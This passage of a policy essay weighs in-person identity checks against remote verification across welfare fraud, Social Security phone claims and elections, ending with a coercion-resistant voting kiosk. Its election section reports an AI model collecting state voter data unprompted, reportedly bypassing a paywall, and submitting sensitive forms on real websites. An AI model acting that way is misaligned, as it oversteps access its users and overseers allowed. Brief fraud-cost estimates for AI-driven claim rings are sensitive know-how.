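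But a visitor could miss the mask and still refuse the traveller. Half of the visitors got a passport with a photograph of a real man who looked somewhat like the mask, and only 8% of them, about two people, accepted the match. That is lower than the 14% in Sydney, though the studies differ too much for a close comparison. It suggests that a ready-made mask gives an impostor no better odds than finding a lookalike. Robertson and colleagues point out that a mask made to match the stolen passport would probably do better, but nobody seems to have tested one.

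A clerk's best defence against a mask may be to get the person to talk. Sanders and colleagues noticed that a mask dulls smiles and frowns, and that its lips cover the wearer's own, which should make sounds such as "b" and "p" harder to pronounce. They warn that relying on a stiff face alone will lead to false suspicion of real people. Robertson and colleagues suggest thermal imaging, or an iris scan, since the mask leaves the eyes uncovered.

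These experiments suggest that once a robot moves well enough, its skin may not give it away. They don't show that an android could pass for a person, because the people under the masks supplied real eyes and human movement, which robot makers still have to imitate.

### A dead mother's identity card

In 2025 an Italian clerk caught a man who had dressed as his dead mother, using only a wig and make-up, to renew her expired identity card. Italy requires people to renew the card in person. The man was a 57-year-old former nurse who lived in Borgo Virgilio, near Mantua. His mother had died in 2022 at the age of 82, and police say he never reported her death (Nadeau and Guy, 2025, *Italian man accused of dressing up as his dead mom*).

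The clerk noticed dark hair on the supposed old woman's neck, hands and chin and told the authorities, who called her back to the office. Car park footage showed the visitor driving in, although the mother had no driving licence. According to the mayor's account in El Cronista, the photograph also didn't match, and officials sent the visitor across the road to the police station to complete the identification. He admitted there that he was impersonating his mother. Police found the mother's mummified body in his laundry room.

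The impostor was caught with the help of a clerk who looked at the whole person, not just his face, a second visit that gave the authorities time to prepare, and police who were close enough to question him. The case doesn't show that clerks usually catch such people, because a 60-year-old daughter in a careful disguise might have left with the card. Nadeau and Guy report that Italian police arrest dozens of people a year for impersonating the dead to collect a pension, but no one can count those who succeed.

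Another Italian mother died in January 2022 near Cagliari in Sardinia. Her son hid her body in a freezer, told the neighbours that she was ill in bed and drew her pension for about two and a half years, collecting about €21,000. Nobody seems to have asked to see her. The police found her body in August 2024, after the neighbours reported their concerns. In December 2026 the son accepted a suspended sentence of eight months, according to *Madre morta nel freezer per continuare a incassare la pensione* (Ripoli, 2026).

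Comparing pension payments with death records would not have caught either man in time, because there was no death record. A yearly visit would have limited the loss in Sardinia to about €8,400, unless the son had also dressed up. This is one of the clearest cases in which seeing a claimant can reveal fraud that a database check cannot.

### Presence by video

Presence by video means a live call in which an official sees, hears and questions a claimant who is somewhere else. The US student-aid order of 2025 treated such a call as equal to showing identification in person. The reasoning seems to be that either way, the official compares a face with a document, asks questions and watches the person react. A call also spares claimants the journey. NIST, however, doesn't accept a call from the claimant's own phone at its highest level of assurance.

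*Not All Challenges Are Equal (2026)* points out that a video call from home is reliable only if the caller is really in front of the camera at that moment. Software can now replace a caller's face with another person's while he moves and talks. The same study cites a transfer of $25 million that followed a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Robertson and colleagues mention criminals who instead wore a silicone mask to impersonate a French minister on video calls and took €80 million from businesses.

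Officials can ask callers to make unexpected gestures, which may expose errors in the generated picture. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* tried this in 108 live sessions, with six people appearing as themselves or posing as 24 others, and found that some gestures helped little or not at all. Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025), in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, use software to estimate where the face in the picture is looking. Whoever runs the call knows what is on the caller's screen, so the software can check whether the gaze makes sense. Their detector was right 82% of the time.

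An accuracy of 82% is too low for a benefit office to refuse anyone on the detector's result. Suppose the detector is right about 82% of both real and fake callers, and 10 callers in 1,000 are fake. It would catch eight of the fake callers, miss two and wrongly flag 178 real ones. An office could still use it to choose whom to invite for a visit.

Even with a perfect picture, officials on a video call can't detain the caller or be sure which country he is in. An office that stores photographs can recognize an impostor on his second visit, but on a video call he can wear a new face for each stolen name. If the notary in the Palm Springs case had worked by video and there had been no fingerprint, the police might have had only a recording of the victim's face.

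A call is also cheaper to attempt. If it takes 20 minutes of an impostor's time at $60 an hour, it costs $20. The fraud then breaks even when 1.3% of calls succeed, compared with 16% of visits. If a program accepts a call in place of a visit, a fraudster can make 12 calls for the cost of one visit. Each call still occupies an official and, for now, usually a human impostor, so video remains a much better barrier to bulk claims than an uploaded selfie. Software that can both generate the face and hold the conversation would eliminate the cost of the impostor's time.

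For people who live far from an office, a kiosk in a library avoids most of these problems, especially if staff can see who is sitting in front of it.

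## Who is kept out by a duty to appear

Some people can't leave home, even to use a kiosk in the village library. Premise 5 of the argument for presence was that the burden on entitled people is smaller than the harm the rule prevents. The calculation for Cheongyang used a guess that a required visit would shut out 2% of entitled residents. Researchers have since measured the effects of closing benefit offices and of a state requiring fingerprints for food, and some of the losses they found were several times larger than 2%.

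### Burdens that sort people

A burden can be useful if it discourages people who would gain little from a benefit. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, used the word "ordeal" for a burden that applicants must bear to qualify and that benefits nobody. Suppose one person would get 100 units of wellbeing from a payment and another only 10. An ordeal that lowers each applicant's wellbeing by 11 units deters the second person from applying, while the first still gains 89.

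An ordeal can even help the people who go through it. In a related model, a government wants to transfer money from a high earner to a low earner but can see only their earnings, so the high earner could work less and collect the money himself. If the low earner works as much as she likes, the government can give her 1.25 units without tempting him to do this. If it makes her earn less than she would choose, copying her becomes much less attractive, and the payment can rise to 1.575, which leaves her better off despite the restriction.

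A duty to appear works as a screen only if it burdens impostors much more than the intended recipients. It can do this when the impostors are hired. If the clerk is careful, a fraudster can spend more on an impostor than the impostor brings in, while a woman entitled to the benefit who gives up the same four hours is almost certain to get her $1,500.

Online paperwork probably now fails the same condition. Long forms were once a nuisance to everybody. AI agents can now fill them in for a fraudster at almost no cost, but the forms are still hard for a person who reads poorly and has no such help.

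Requiring a journey can also keep out the people who most need help. Waiting costs well-paid people more in lost earnings, but a long bus ride or a flight of steps is harder for someone who is ill, and a poor person may have to borrow a car. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) shows in an appendix that the standard model gives the opposite result if the burden is heavier for less able people, for example because it takes mental effort. Nichols and Zeckhauser mention a little girl with viral encephalitis whose care Medicaid would cover only if she stayed in hospital, although she preferred to be at home and the hospital cost more. President Reagan had the rule waived for her, but most people whom a rule fits badly don't come to a president's attention.

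Some experiments have found that burdens screen out people with less need. Deshpande and Li describe a trial in Indonesia in which households had to apply in person for a welfare program that normally enrolled people automatically. The requirement mostly screened out households with higher incomes. In an American trial, researchers helped people enrol in food stamps if they probably qualified. With this help, the average recipient got a smaller benefit and was healthier, which suggests that the paperwork had been discouraging people with less need.

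In Indonesia, putting the test centre further away reduced applications without improving the targeting, as a reader pointed out on the development blog Roving Bandit (2012). The improvement in targeting seems to have come from requiring people to apply at all.

These results also matter less for a payment like Cheongyang's, which is meant for every resident. Excluding a well-off resident is a mistake, just as excluding a poor one is, because the county wants to screen out only people who don't live there.

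### When the nearest office closes

The US Social Security Administration has about 1,230 field offices that help people apply for disability benefits. State examiners elsewhere make the medical decisions, so closing a field office makes it harder to apply without changing who decides. Deshpande and Li studied 118 closings. They compared areas before and after they lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later.

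Applications fell by 10% in the areas around a closed office, and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. Both effects lasted at least two years. The losses were largest among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

The people who gave up seem to have had stronger cases than average, because awards fell by a larger percentage than applications. Each postal area lost 3.3 applications and 2.6 awards per quarter. If the remaining applicants did as well as before, about 79% of those who gave up would have qualified, compared with about 49% of all applicants before the closing. That may overstate the difference, since some people who still applied may have been turned down for lack of help with the forms.

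Distance explains little of the drop in applications. Driving to the nearest open office took about 10 minutes longer, and public transport about 37 minutes longer. Deshpande and Li attribute 4% of the drop to the extra driving, 54% to crowding at neighbouring offices and 42% to other burdens of switching offices. Crowding may matter more because many people contact their local office by phone, and a crowded office answers more slowly. If so, a duty to appear could also harm people who never have to travel, because every additional visitor takes up staff time.

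Deshpande and Li estimate that the closings cost society 5.4 times what they saved, a net loss of $1.2 billion. This estimate assumes the government's standard of who is disabled enough to deserve benefits. Under a stricter standard the harm is smaller, and if only the most severely disabled people count as deserving, the closings produce a small gain.

None of these closings required anyone to appear, and a disability claim takes far more paperwork than a Korean county's application form, so 10% is not a forecast for Cheongyang. But the county's break-even point depends heavily on the 2% guess. If a required visit shut out 10% of residents, the county would have to stop about 2,570 false claims to break even, instead of about 620. That would be one false claim for every nine or ten real residents.

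### Fingerprints at the ration shop

India's public distribution system sells subsidized grain to about 800 million people through local dealers. In Jharkhand, a poor eastern state, dealers once diverted most of it. The state then began requiring cardholders to prove their identity at the shop with a fingerprint linked to Aadhaar, the national biometric identity number. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar ran a randomized trial across 132 subdistricts. The requirement began in 87 of them and reached the others in May 2017.

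On its own, the fingerprint check didn't reduce the diversion of grain, but it made it harder for people, especially vulnerable ones, to collect their food. The economist Drèze and his co-authors, who had surveyed 890 households in the state, called the result "pain without gain". In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, they explained that at most 3% of ration cards were fake. Dealers stole mainly by giving real people less than their due or by recording sales that never took place. The fingerprint check couldn't prevent this because it confirmed who was at the counter without measuring how much rice she took home.

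In July 2017 the state began to deduct grain from a dealer's next delivery if fingerprint records showed that he should still have some in stock. Many dealers had already disposed of that grain, and they passed 49% of the cut on to their customers. In the first month, the number of people who received nothing rose by 1.6 million, or 13% of all beneficiaries in the areas that had started first. The state dropped the policy within four months and brought it back a year later.

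The state also cancelled ration cards that nobody had linked to an Aadhaar number, and described them as fake. A sample survey by the same researchers found that close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households, The Wire reports. The government gave totals ranging from 300,000 to 1.16 million cancellations, so between about 260,000 and a million genuine households may have lost their cards. One of these was the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger.

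*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) concludes that corruption fell, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. Drèze and his co-authors object that the randomized part of the study found no fall in corruption, and that the later fall came from a policy that failed within months. They seem to be right about what the experiment showed. Muralidharan and his colleagues reply that the deductions would have been impossible without digital records, and that a fresh start, without penalties for old stock, might have worked, which is plausible but untested.

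This harm came mostly from the machine that had to recognize people and from the database behind it. Travel added little, since people already went to the shop for their grain. An office that uses such a system to spot repeat claimants should therefore count the people whose fingers the scanner can't read when it assesses the harm from its presence rule.

Biometric checks can work much better than this. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, studied a randomized rollout of smartcards for pensions and public-works wages in Andhra Pradesh, covering 157 subdistricts and 19 million people. Payments became faster and less corrupt, and people did not lose access. Muralidharan and colleagues' first policy suggestion from a decade of such research is to build safeguards into the system.

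### Social Security's plan to end identity checks by phone

In 2025 the Social Security Administration nearly required millions of people to appear in person. About 40% of claims came in by phone. According to the newsletter Popular Information, callers gave their Social Security number, date of birth and parents' names, and the agency compared the claim with records such as tax returns and bank statements.

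On March 13 Doris Diaz, a senior Social Security official, proposed in an internal memo that callers should prove their identity online or go to an office with documents. She estimated that this would bring 75,000 to 85,000 more people to the offices every week, or about four million a year. Popular Information calculated that the higher figure would have raised visits by 14%. Diaz also expected "longer wait times and processing time" and "increased challenges for vulnerable populations", according to *Proposed Trump policy could force thousands of citizens applying for Social Security* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). At the same time, the agency planned to cut 7,000 jobs, about 12% of its workforce.

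Officials justified the plan as a defence against fraud. Elon Musk, whose Department of Government Efficiency was reorganizing the agency, and Vice President Vance said that about 40% of the calls were fraudulent. The agency's statistic was that about 40% of direct-deposit fraud, in which a thief redirects somebody's payments to another bank account, involved a phone call. That figure does not measure the share of calls that were fraudulent.

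The agency announced the rule on March 18, to take effect on March 31 (Hussein (2025)). Eight days later it postponed the start to April 14 and exempted people claiming disability benefits, Medicare and Supplemental Security Income, a payment for poor people who are old or disabled. SSA explained in *Social Security Updates Recently Announced Identity Proofing Requirements* (2025) that officials have several other chances to check identity while deciding those claims. It also promised to waive the rule in extreme cases such as terminal illness, but only with documents and a manager's approval.

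That left retired people, widows, widowers and children. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a left-leaning think tank, calculated that about six million older Americans live more than 45 miles, round trip and in a straight line, from their nearest Social Security office. Nearly eight million have a medical condition or disability that makes travel difficult. Alaska has three offices, and some of its communities have no road to any of them. According to CBPP's *Abruptly Eliminating Social Security Phone Services Threatens Access to Benefits*, more than 60% of people already waited over 28 days for an appointment. Survivors' benefits have no online application, so newly bereaved families would have had to apply in person.

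AARP, which represents older Americans, organized much of the opposition, and its members sent more than two million emails (Illinois Times). On April 8, six days before the start date, the agency announced that people could keep claiming by phone. It gave no reason, according to Layne's Reuters report. A White House official said that the agency's anti-fraud team had quickly built software that could check every phone claim (NHPR's *Trump administration changes course on in-person requirements for Social Security* (2025)). Campaigners credited the protests. Both the protests and the software may have mattered, since the software gave the agency a way to back down.

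Under the final rule, only callers whom the software flagged had to visit an office. The agency expected to flag about 70,000 of 4.5 million phone claims a year (NBC San Diego), or 1.6%. AARP's *Social Security Drops Most Restrictions on Benefit Claims by Phone* incorrectly gives the share as less than 0.2%.

By the middle of May, the software had checked more than 110,000 phone claims and flagged fewer than 1% of them. Two claims had a high probability of being fraudulent. An internal document concluded that "no significant fraud has been detected", according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025). Holding each claim for three days to run the check had slowed retirement claims by 25%, and the agency then dropped the hold.

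The software that found two suspicious claims may have missed others, and publicity may have deterred some thieves. But if even 1% of claims were undetected frauds, 1,100 false claims would have left no trace in the agency's records, which seems unlikely for a benefit that depends on decades of recorded earnings.

Direct-deposit fraud is a more serious problem. The acting commissioner put it at over $100 million a year, according to FactCheck.org's *What Are the ID Verification Changes for Social Security?* If 40% of that involves phone calls, phone fraud comes to about $40 million, or 0.003% of the $1.5 trillion that the agency pays out. (Nextgov/FCW's figure of less than 0.0003% seems to be ten times too low.) In four weeks, new tools blocked requests to change the bank details of more than 20,000 people because the caller failed a security test. According to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes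 phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud*, up to 72% of these callers never tried again, which the agency called a strong sign that many were not genuine. They might equally have been pensioners who gave up. The agency could have checked by phoning a few hundred of the beneficiaries on the numbers it already held.

In July the agency tried again, with a rule that callers would need a one-time code from their online account even to change an address or ask for a tax form. It expected the rule to send 3.4 million more people a year to its offices. With an existing restriction on bank changes, that would mean 5.3 million extra trips, or 17% more than the year before (CBPP, *Trump Administration Plans to Force Millions More Seniors and People With Disabilities*). After more protests, the agency said the code was optional (Axios, *Trump administration rolls out new Social Security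 hurdles, then says they're optional*, 2025). But in August its internal instructions still required staff to demand the code for bank changes (Government Executive, 2025).

By December the agency was planning to cut office visits from 31 million a year to at most 15 million, according to Biometric Update's *Social Security Administration's digital wall will deny access to beneficiaries*. The people who would have struggled to reach an office under the first plan often can't use a website either, so losing either the phone line or the office can shut them out.

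### Weighing lost claims against false ones

Suppose a benefits office receives a million applications, and 1% are false claims that it would otherwise pay. A compulsory visit that stops 90% of the false claims and deters 3% of the entitled applicants would prevent 9,000 false claims and 29,700 valid ones.

If a lost claim and a false payment are equally bad, the rule does more than three times as much harm as good. It breaks even when the fraud rate f satisfies

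0.9 × f = 0.03 × (1 − f),

which gives f ≈ 3.2%.

But the two mistakes need not be equally bad. The Better Government Lab, a collaboration between Georgetown University and the University of Michigan, asked more than 2,200 Americans how many ineligible people they would accept on a program so that 1,000 eligible people could get help. The average answer was about 192, according to Route Fifty's *How governments can balance fraud prevention with benefit accessibility*. Respondents therefore minded one false payment about as much as five lost claims. At that rate, the 29,700 lost claims are as bad as about 5,700 false ones, and the rule prevents more harm than it causes.

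| How bad is a lost claim? | The 29,700 lost claims count as | Fraud rate at which the rule breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| About a fifth as bad as a false payment (the survey) | 5,700 | 0.6% |
| Equally bad | 29,700 | 3.2% |
| Three times as bad | 89,100 | 9.1% |

The survey is useful evidence of what voters will tolerate, but a program need not adopt its ratio, because millions of taxpayers share the cost of a false payment, while a lost claim can leave one family unable to pay its rent. Respondents also split fairly evenly when asked directly, with 1,021 against reducing documentation requirements and 941 in favour. Those in favour were more willing than those against to pay extra tax for the policy they preferred.

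The fraud rate in this formula should include only fraud that a visit can stop. Much of Britain's benefit fraud involves undeclared earnings, so its overall rate would be misleading. Requiring visits for pandemic unemployment insurance in the United States would probably have passed even the strictest test in the table if offices had been open, because fraud ran at 11% to 15% and involved a great deal of identity theft. Requiring them for Social Security's phone claims fails all three tests, because there were two probable frauds in 110,000 claims, a rate of 0.002%. A visit requirement that stopped both would do more harm than good if it kept out three entitled people, or about a dozen at the survey's exchange rate.

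The share of entitled people whom a required visit deters matters just as much. If it were 10%, as large as the drop in applications after the office closings, a program that considers keeping out an entitled person as bad as accepting a fraudulent claim would need 10% fraud to justify the rule.

Supporters of presence can object that these sums use past fraud rates. AI agents make it cheap to file false claims, so a program that has little fraud now could have a great deal next year. In the example, the rule breaks even if it stops 33,000 false claims that the office would otherwise pay. If remote checks stop 99% of attempts and each attempt costs $1, a well-organised ring could reach that number by spending $3.3 million, and would collect $49.5 million at $1,500 a claim.

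This is a good reason to prepare for in-person checks and measure fraud continuously, but a weaker reason to impose the checks in advance, because entitled people start losing benefits on the first day. An agency could publish the fraud rate at which it would start requiring visits, and test the requirement in a few randomly chosen areas to see how many people stop claiming.

### Bringing the check to the claimant

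Disability law in many countries already forbids a presence rule with no exceptions. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires state and local governments to make reasonable modifications to their rules for disabled people, unless a change would fundamentally alter the program. The Rehabilitation Act puts similar duties on federal agencies and on programs that receive federal money, and Britain's Equality Act requires "reasonable adjustments". An agency might argue that allowing a video call would fundamentally alter a check meant to establish physical presence, but that argument fails if an official can visit the claimant.

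According to NELP's *Identity Verification* (2023), a brief from an American group that campaigns for workers, federal guidance on unemployment insurance tells states to provide alternatives for people with barriers such as a disability or limited English. States that check identity online must also offer a non-digital option. NELP wants states to always offer an in-person check but never require one. It also wants offices to accept expired documents, since an expired driving licence still shows who someone is. One worker's birth certificate was rejected because it had too many folds.

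Every exception helps honest people who can't attend, and each can also help somebody who is hiding a proxy.

Home visits are closest to the original check, because the official and the claimant still meet in person. If a visit takes 90 minutes of staff time at $60 an hour, it costs $90. Visiting all 29,700 people whom the rule would otherwise deter would cost about $2.7 million and protect $44.6 million in benefits, at $1,500 each. But these people are hard to find, because those who give up don't usually tell the office why. A visit to the flat near Cagliari, where a son said that his mother was ill in bed, would have exposed his fraud within minutes. But an official who works alone in other people's homes can record visits that never happened more easily than a clerk whom colleagues can see. A relative who controls the claimant's money is also likely to be sitting beside her when the official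 asks whether anyone else controls it. Sending staff in pairs, or a different official each year, would help with both problems.

Mobile teams can see a whole village in a day at much lower cost. They work well as long as they can reach the central register. If a team works offline and uploads its records a week later, one hired person could follow the van and claim under a different name in each village. The office can prevent this by paying only after it has compared all the records, which makes honest claimants wait a few days.

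Post offices are already close to most people. The US Labor Department arranged for claimants in participating states to prove their identity at a postal counter, starting with Arkansas and then Hawaii, where the service expanded quickly after the Maui wildfires. But if an agency uses a thousand counters, a fraudster can look for the most careless clerk or the one most willing to take a bribe. The agency can watch for this by comparing approval rates across counters and by sending in test claimants with the wrong papers.

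Asking only flagged claimants to appear avoids most of the harm. Suppose that in the example above, software flags 80% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. If the visits work as before, they stop 7,200 false claims and lose 1,485 true ones, compared with 9,000 and 29,700 when everybody has to come. The rule would then be worthwhile at a fraud rate of about 0.2%. Even if 10% of the flagged people with true claims gave up, the rule would lose 4,950 true claims, still fewer than the false claims it stopped.

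But flagging brings back the dependence on remote checks, since an agent that knows what the software looks for can try to avoid being flagged. Also calling in a small random share of the other claimants would make this less reliable. Innocent people also get flagged. The SSA flagged up to 550 phone claims for each one that looked fraudulent. Using fraud-detection software, Michigan accused more than 40,000 people of unemployment fraud over two years and demanded repayment with penalties of 400%. An audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong, and more than a thousand people went bankrupt (Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*). Michigan treated the software's flags as proof. A flag that leads only to an appointment does much less damage, provided the claimant learns why, can get there, and is paid for the weeks spent waiting.

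Representatives are the hardest case. A bedridden man may need his daughter to attend for him, and refusing her would exclude him. But if she attends, the agency doesn't see him and loses that evidence that he is alive, willing and in charge of his money. On paper, the Sardinian son would have looked like a suitable representative. An agency that accepts representatives should therefore have an official see the person they act for at some point, perhaps once a year at home. It should also limit how many people each representative can act for. With a limit of three, a fraudster with 500 stolen names would need 167 helpers. The limit can't apply to a care-home manager who acts for 60 residents, but an official can visit all 60 in a day or two.

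## Elections: registering, voting and signing

A care-home manager who collects payments for 60 residents can show an inspector the accounts afterwards. If she also fills in their 60 postal ballots, no inspector can find out whether she followed their wishes, because ballots are secret. Each voter's control over their ballot therefore has to be secure when the vote is cast.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an AI agent registering a voter, obtaining or casting a ballot, changing a count or signing an official petition. The table shows where an agent could try, mainly in the United States.

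| Step | Remote route | What an agent could do in bulk | What ties the step to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering | Web or postal form in most states | Register stolen names, change voters' addresses, challenge real voters | A licence or Social Security number in state records |
| Requesting a ballot | Web form, letter or email | Request ballots in other people's names | The postal address on record |
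| Casting a vote | Post, email for some voters, the internet in Estonia | Vote with stolen details, or pay voters for proof of their votes | A signature, an identity card or a polling official |
| Counting | None for the public | Break into the machines that count or report | Paper ballots and observers |
| Signing a petition | Websites in some places | Sign under thousands of names | The voter register, or only an email address |

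### Registration

Most American states let people register online. Applicants typically give a driving licence number or the last four digits of a Social Security number, which the state compares with its records, but fraudsters can buy both. Harvard researchers estimated in 2017 that an attacker with such data could submit changes to 1% of the registrations in 35 states and Washington, DC, for roughly $10,000 to $25,000. If someone changed a voter's address, she might never receive her postal ballot.

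An agent would make this attack easier, but it was already cheap, and there appears to be no record of anyone trying it on that scale. One reason may be that a false registration doesn't produce a vote by itself. Someone who has registered 5,000 invented voters still has to send people to polling stations or collect 5,000 postal ballots.

Activists can also use software against real voters, because most states let private citizens challenge other people's registrations. The Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) describes how a handful of activists in Georgia used simple data matching to challenge close to 100,000 registrations. Some activists now use EagleAI, a program that compares voter lists with sources such as online obituaries and prepares challenge forms in a few clicks. Requiring voters to appear would not prevent this, and could make it worse if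 challenged voters had to defend themselves in person. Requiring challengers to appear would help more. If they had to sign for each name at a counter, at five minutes a name, 100,000 challenges would take about 8,300 hours.

The closest recorded case of an AI agent acting on its own with election data also comes from Georgia. *Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data* (Wickert and Groves, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude collected voter data from the state unprompted. Anthropic said the model took only aggregate counts and never entered the registration system. The headline of Curi and Isenstadt's *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (2026) makes the incident sound more serious, while state officials said the data was public and there had been no breach. The disagreement may arise because the state sells the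 voter data from which anyone could calculate such counts.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also lists cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company doesn't name the websites, so there is no evidence that any of the forms concerned an election. But an agent that makes this mistake on one government site could also make it on a voter registration site.

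People who use AI to deceive voters are a more immediate concern. Markovic (2026) reports in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* that the FBI warned in October of scams that used cloned voices of candidates and phony registration pages to steal money and data. A thief could use the stolen details to impersonate a voter on a real registration site.

### Requesting, casting and counting ballots

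In July 2012 a computer program sent more than 2,500 false requests for postal ballots to the elections website of Miami-Dade County, Florida. The office's software flagged them, and no ballots went out. An AI agent could space out its requests and make them look more natural, but somebody would still have to intercept the ballots, because officials post them to voters. Many states also compare the signature on the returned envelope with one on file.

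Email voting lacks this protection. Many states let some military voters and voters with disabilities return scanned ballots by email, which by default is neither encrypted nor authenticated. In *TRIP*, Merino, Colombo and colleagues (2025) call this a "worst-of-all-worlds" answer to the demand for online voting. Returning a ballot by email is probably the step where an agent with stolen details would need the least human help.

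Most known uses of AI in American elections have tried to change what voters believe. Before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, a political operative commissioned robocalls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told people to save their votes for the general election. The recording reportedly cost $1 to make, according to the Brennan Center. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) reports that, before the 2026 midterms, researchers got several chatbots to produce realistic photographs of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox. Requiring people to vote in person would not stop either kind of deception, because both reach voters at home.

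The public takes no remote part in counting, but an agent might break into the machines that scan ballots or publish totals. Paper ballots are the main defence. In one kind of risk-limiting audit, officials draw ballots at random and compare each with the machine's record of it. With a two-point margin, checking about 310 ballots and finding no discrepancy keeps the chance of confirming a wrong winner below 5%, however many people voted. Voters also have to notice if a machine prints the wrong choice on their ballot. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (Merino, Azhir and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment with altered printouts in which only 6.6% of participants reported the error to staff.

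### Petitions

The British Parliament's petition website asks for little more than a name, an email address and a postcode, and Parliament considers a debate once a petition has 100,000 signatures. In 2016 officials removed about 77,000 fraudulent signatures from a petition for a second referendum on leaving the European Union. About 39,000 signatures apparently came from Vatican City, which has fewer than 1,000 residents. An AI agent would probably use more believable addresses, making its fake signatures harder to detect.

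American candidates and campaigns for ballot measures usually collect signatures on paper, often by paying people to approach voters in person. The collector may be the only witness that the voter was there. In Michigan in 2022, officials found that 36 collectors had handed in at least 68,000 invalid signatures for several candidates, and five candidates for governor lost their places on the ballot. The collectors who cheated were the people meant to confirm that each signer was present. Signing online with a state-issued digital identity would probably be safer than signing on paper for a collector.

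### What the voting booth adds

At a polling station, an official checks the voter's name off a list so that she can't vote twice. She then marks her ballot alone in a booth. A vote-buyer can pay her $50 and walk her to the door, but he can't see how she votes, and she has no ordinary way to prove it afterwards. If one in five of the people he pays votes as agreed, each of those votes costs him $250.

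A vote buyer can watch a voter fill in a postal ballot and then post it himself. Online voting can make buying votes even easier if the system gives voters a receipt showing how they voted. Merino and colleagues warn of "dark DAOs", online organisations run by code that could buy votes anonymously and across borders. With AI agents, one operator could bargain with a million voters and have software check every receipt. Requiring voters to prove that they are unique human beings would not help, because the sellers are real voters selling one vote each.

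The booth doesn't protect voters who photograph their ballots. Merino and colleagues asked 150 people in Boston about four ways of buying or coercing votes, and the participants rated payment for ballot selfies the most likely. A voter with a phone or camera glasses could also bring an AI agent into the booth to watch or advise her. Only 59% of the participants said they would be willing to lock up their devices before entering a booth to register for online voting.

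### A kiosk that prints decoys

In 2005 the cryptographers Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson proposed a way to protect people who vote remotely. Each voter has one real credential and can have decoys that look the same. The system accepts votes cast with any of them but silently leaves those cast with decoys out of the count. A vote-buyer can't tell whether he has bought a decoy, even if the seller wants to convince him that her credential is real.

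The credentials must be issued so that the voter knows which one is real but can't prove it to anyone else. TRIP, the registration part of a voting system called Votegral, does this by having the voter visit an office.

1. An official checks the voter's identity and gives her a ticket for a private booth with a kiosk, a pen and a pile of envelopes. Each envelope has its own random code.
2. She scans the ticket, and the kiosk prints a symbol and a first code on a receipt.
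3. She picks an envelope with the same symbol and scans its code.
4. The kiosk prints two more codes. She puts the receipt in the envelope and marks it in a way she will recognize as the real one.
5. To make a decoy, she scans an envelope first, and the kiosk then prints the whole receipt at once. She can make several.
6. She shows one of the envelopes to an official at the exit. Later she scans the real one with a phone she trusts.

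Each receipt contains a mathematical proof that its credential is real, but the proof is sound only if the kiosk printed the first code before it saw the envelope. A simpler proof of the same type shows why. Suppose the kiosk claims to know a secret number x behind a public value y = g^x, in a number system where nobody can feasibly work back from y to x. It picks a random number r and prints t = g^r. The voter then gives it a random number c, and it answers with s = r + c × x. Anyone can check that

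g^s = t × y^c.

A kiosk that doesn't have x will almost certainly fail the check if it has to print t before it receives c. If it receives c first, it can pick any s, calculate t = g^s / y^c and pass without x. The finished numbers look the same either way. The voter knows which credential is real because she saw the order in which the kiosk printed the codes, but nobody else can tell the order from her receipt.

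All of a voter's credentials also carry the same encrypted copy of the real credential's key. After the election, several servers shuffle these copies and the ballots, disguise the keys, count only the ballots whose keys match, and publish proofs that they did this correctly. A voter who isn't under pressure can check the kiosk's work instead of trusting it, but a coerced voter has to trust the office not to reveal which credential is real.

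The dissertation *Votegral* covers the whole system and describes it as the first of its kind with evidence that people can use it. C4DT's project listing for *Votegral* shows that Ford's laboratory is still working on the software. No country appears to have used the system in an election.

#### The user study

Merino and colleagues recruited 150 participants in a suburban park and paid each $20. The participants watched a video, used a mock kiosk and voted in a mock election on a borrowed phone. Thirty saw only real credentials, and the other 120 also learned about decoys.

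Of the 150 participants, 95% made their credentials without help, and 83% did everything correctly, including voting with the real credential. Earlier studies found success rates of 50% and 60% for two in-person voting systems that resist coercion, and 93% for another in-person system. Of the 120 participants who learned about decoys, 96% understood what they were for, and 53% said they would make some in a real election.

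In the study, 92 people made decoys, and nine of them failed to vote with their real credential. One had thrown it away. Some of the others may have treated the researcher as the coercer and used a decoy on purpose. If all nine were mistakes, the same rate (nine in 120, or 7.5%) among a million online voters would mean 75,000 lost votes. The system can't warn these voters, because a coercer could see the warning too. The study lasted about half an hour, and people might confuse their envelopes more often after two years.

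Sixty participants used a kiosk that the researchers had rigged to issue only decoys and that asked for the envelope too early. Ten percent of those who had seen the ordinary video reported this to the staff, compared with 47% of those whose video had warned them about hacked kiosks. Even at the 10% rate, a kiosk that gave 50 voters only decoys would have just a 0.5% chance of going unreported, which is good protection if officials investigate the first complaint.

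Merino and Ford (2025), in *Coercion-Resistant E-voting and Proof of Personhood*, adapt the kiosk to pseudonym parties. Guests would leave the closed hall with a single-use ticket and exchange it for real and decoy credentials in a private booth nearby. This adds a long queue. With ten booths and three minutes per guest, 500 guests would take two and a half hours.

### A husband who watches all day

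Pressure from family is harder to guard against than a stranger offering cash. A husband who wants to choose his wife's vote, for example, may rarely leave her alone. In the Boston study, 26% of participants said that they or someone they knew had experienced coercion or vote-buying, and relatives were the most common source, at 15%. Because the question also covered people the participants knew, these figures don't show how many voters are coerced.

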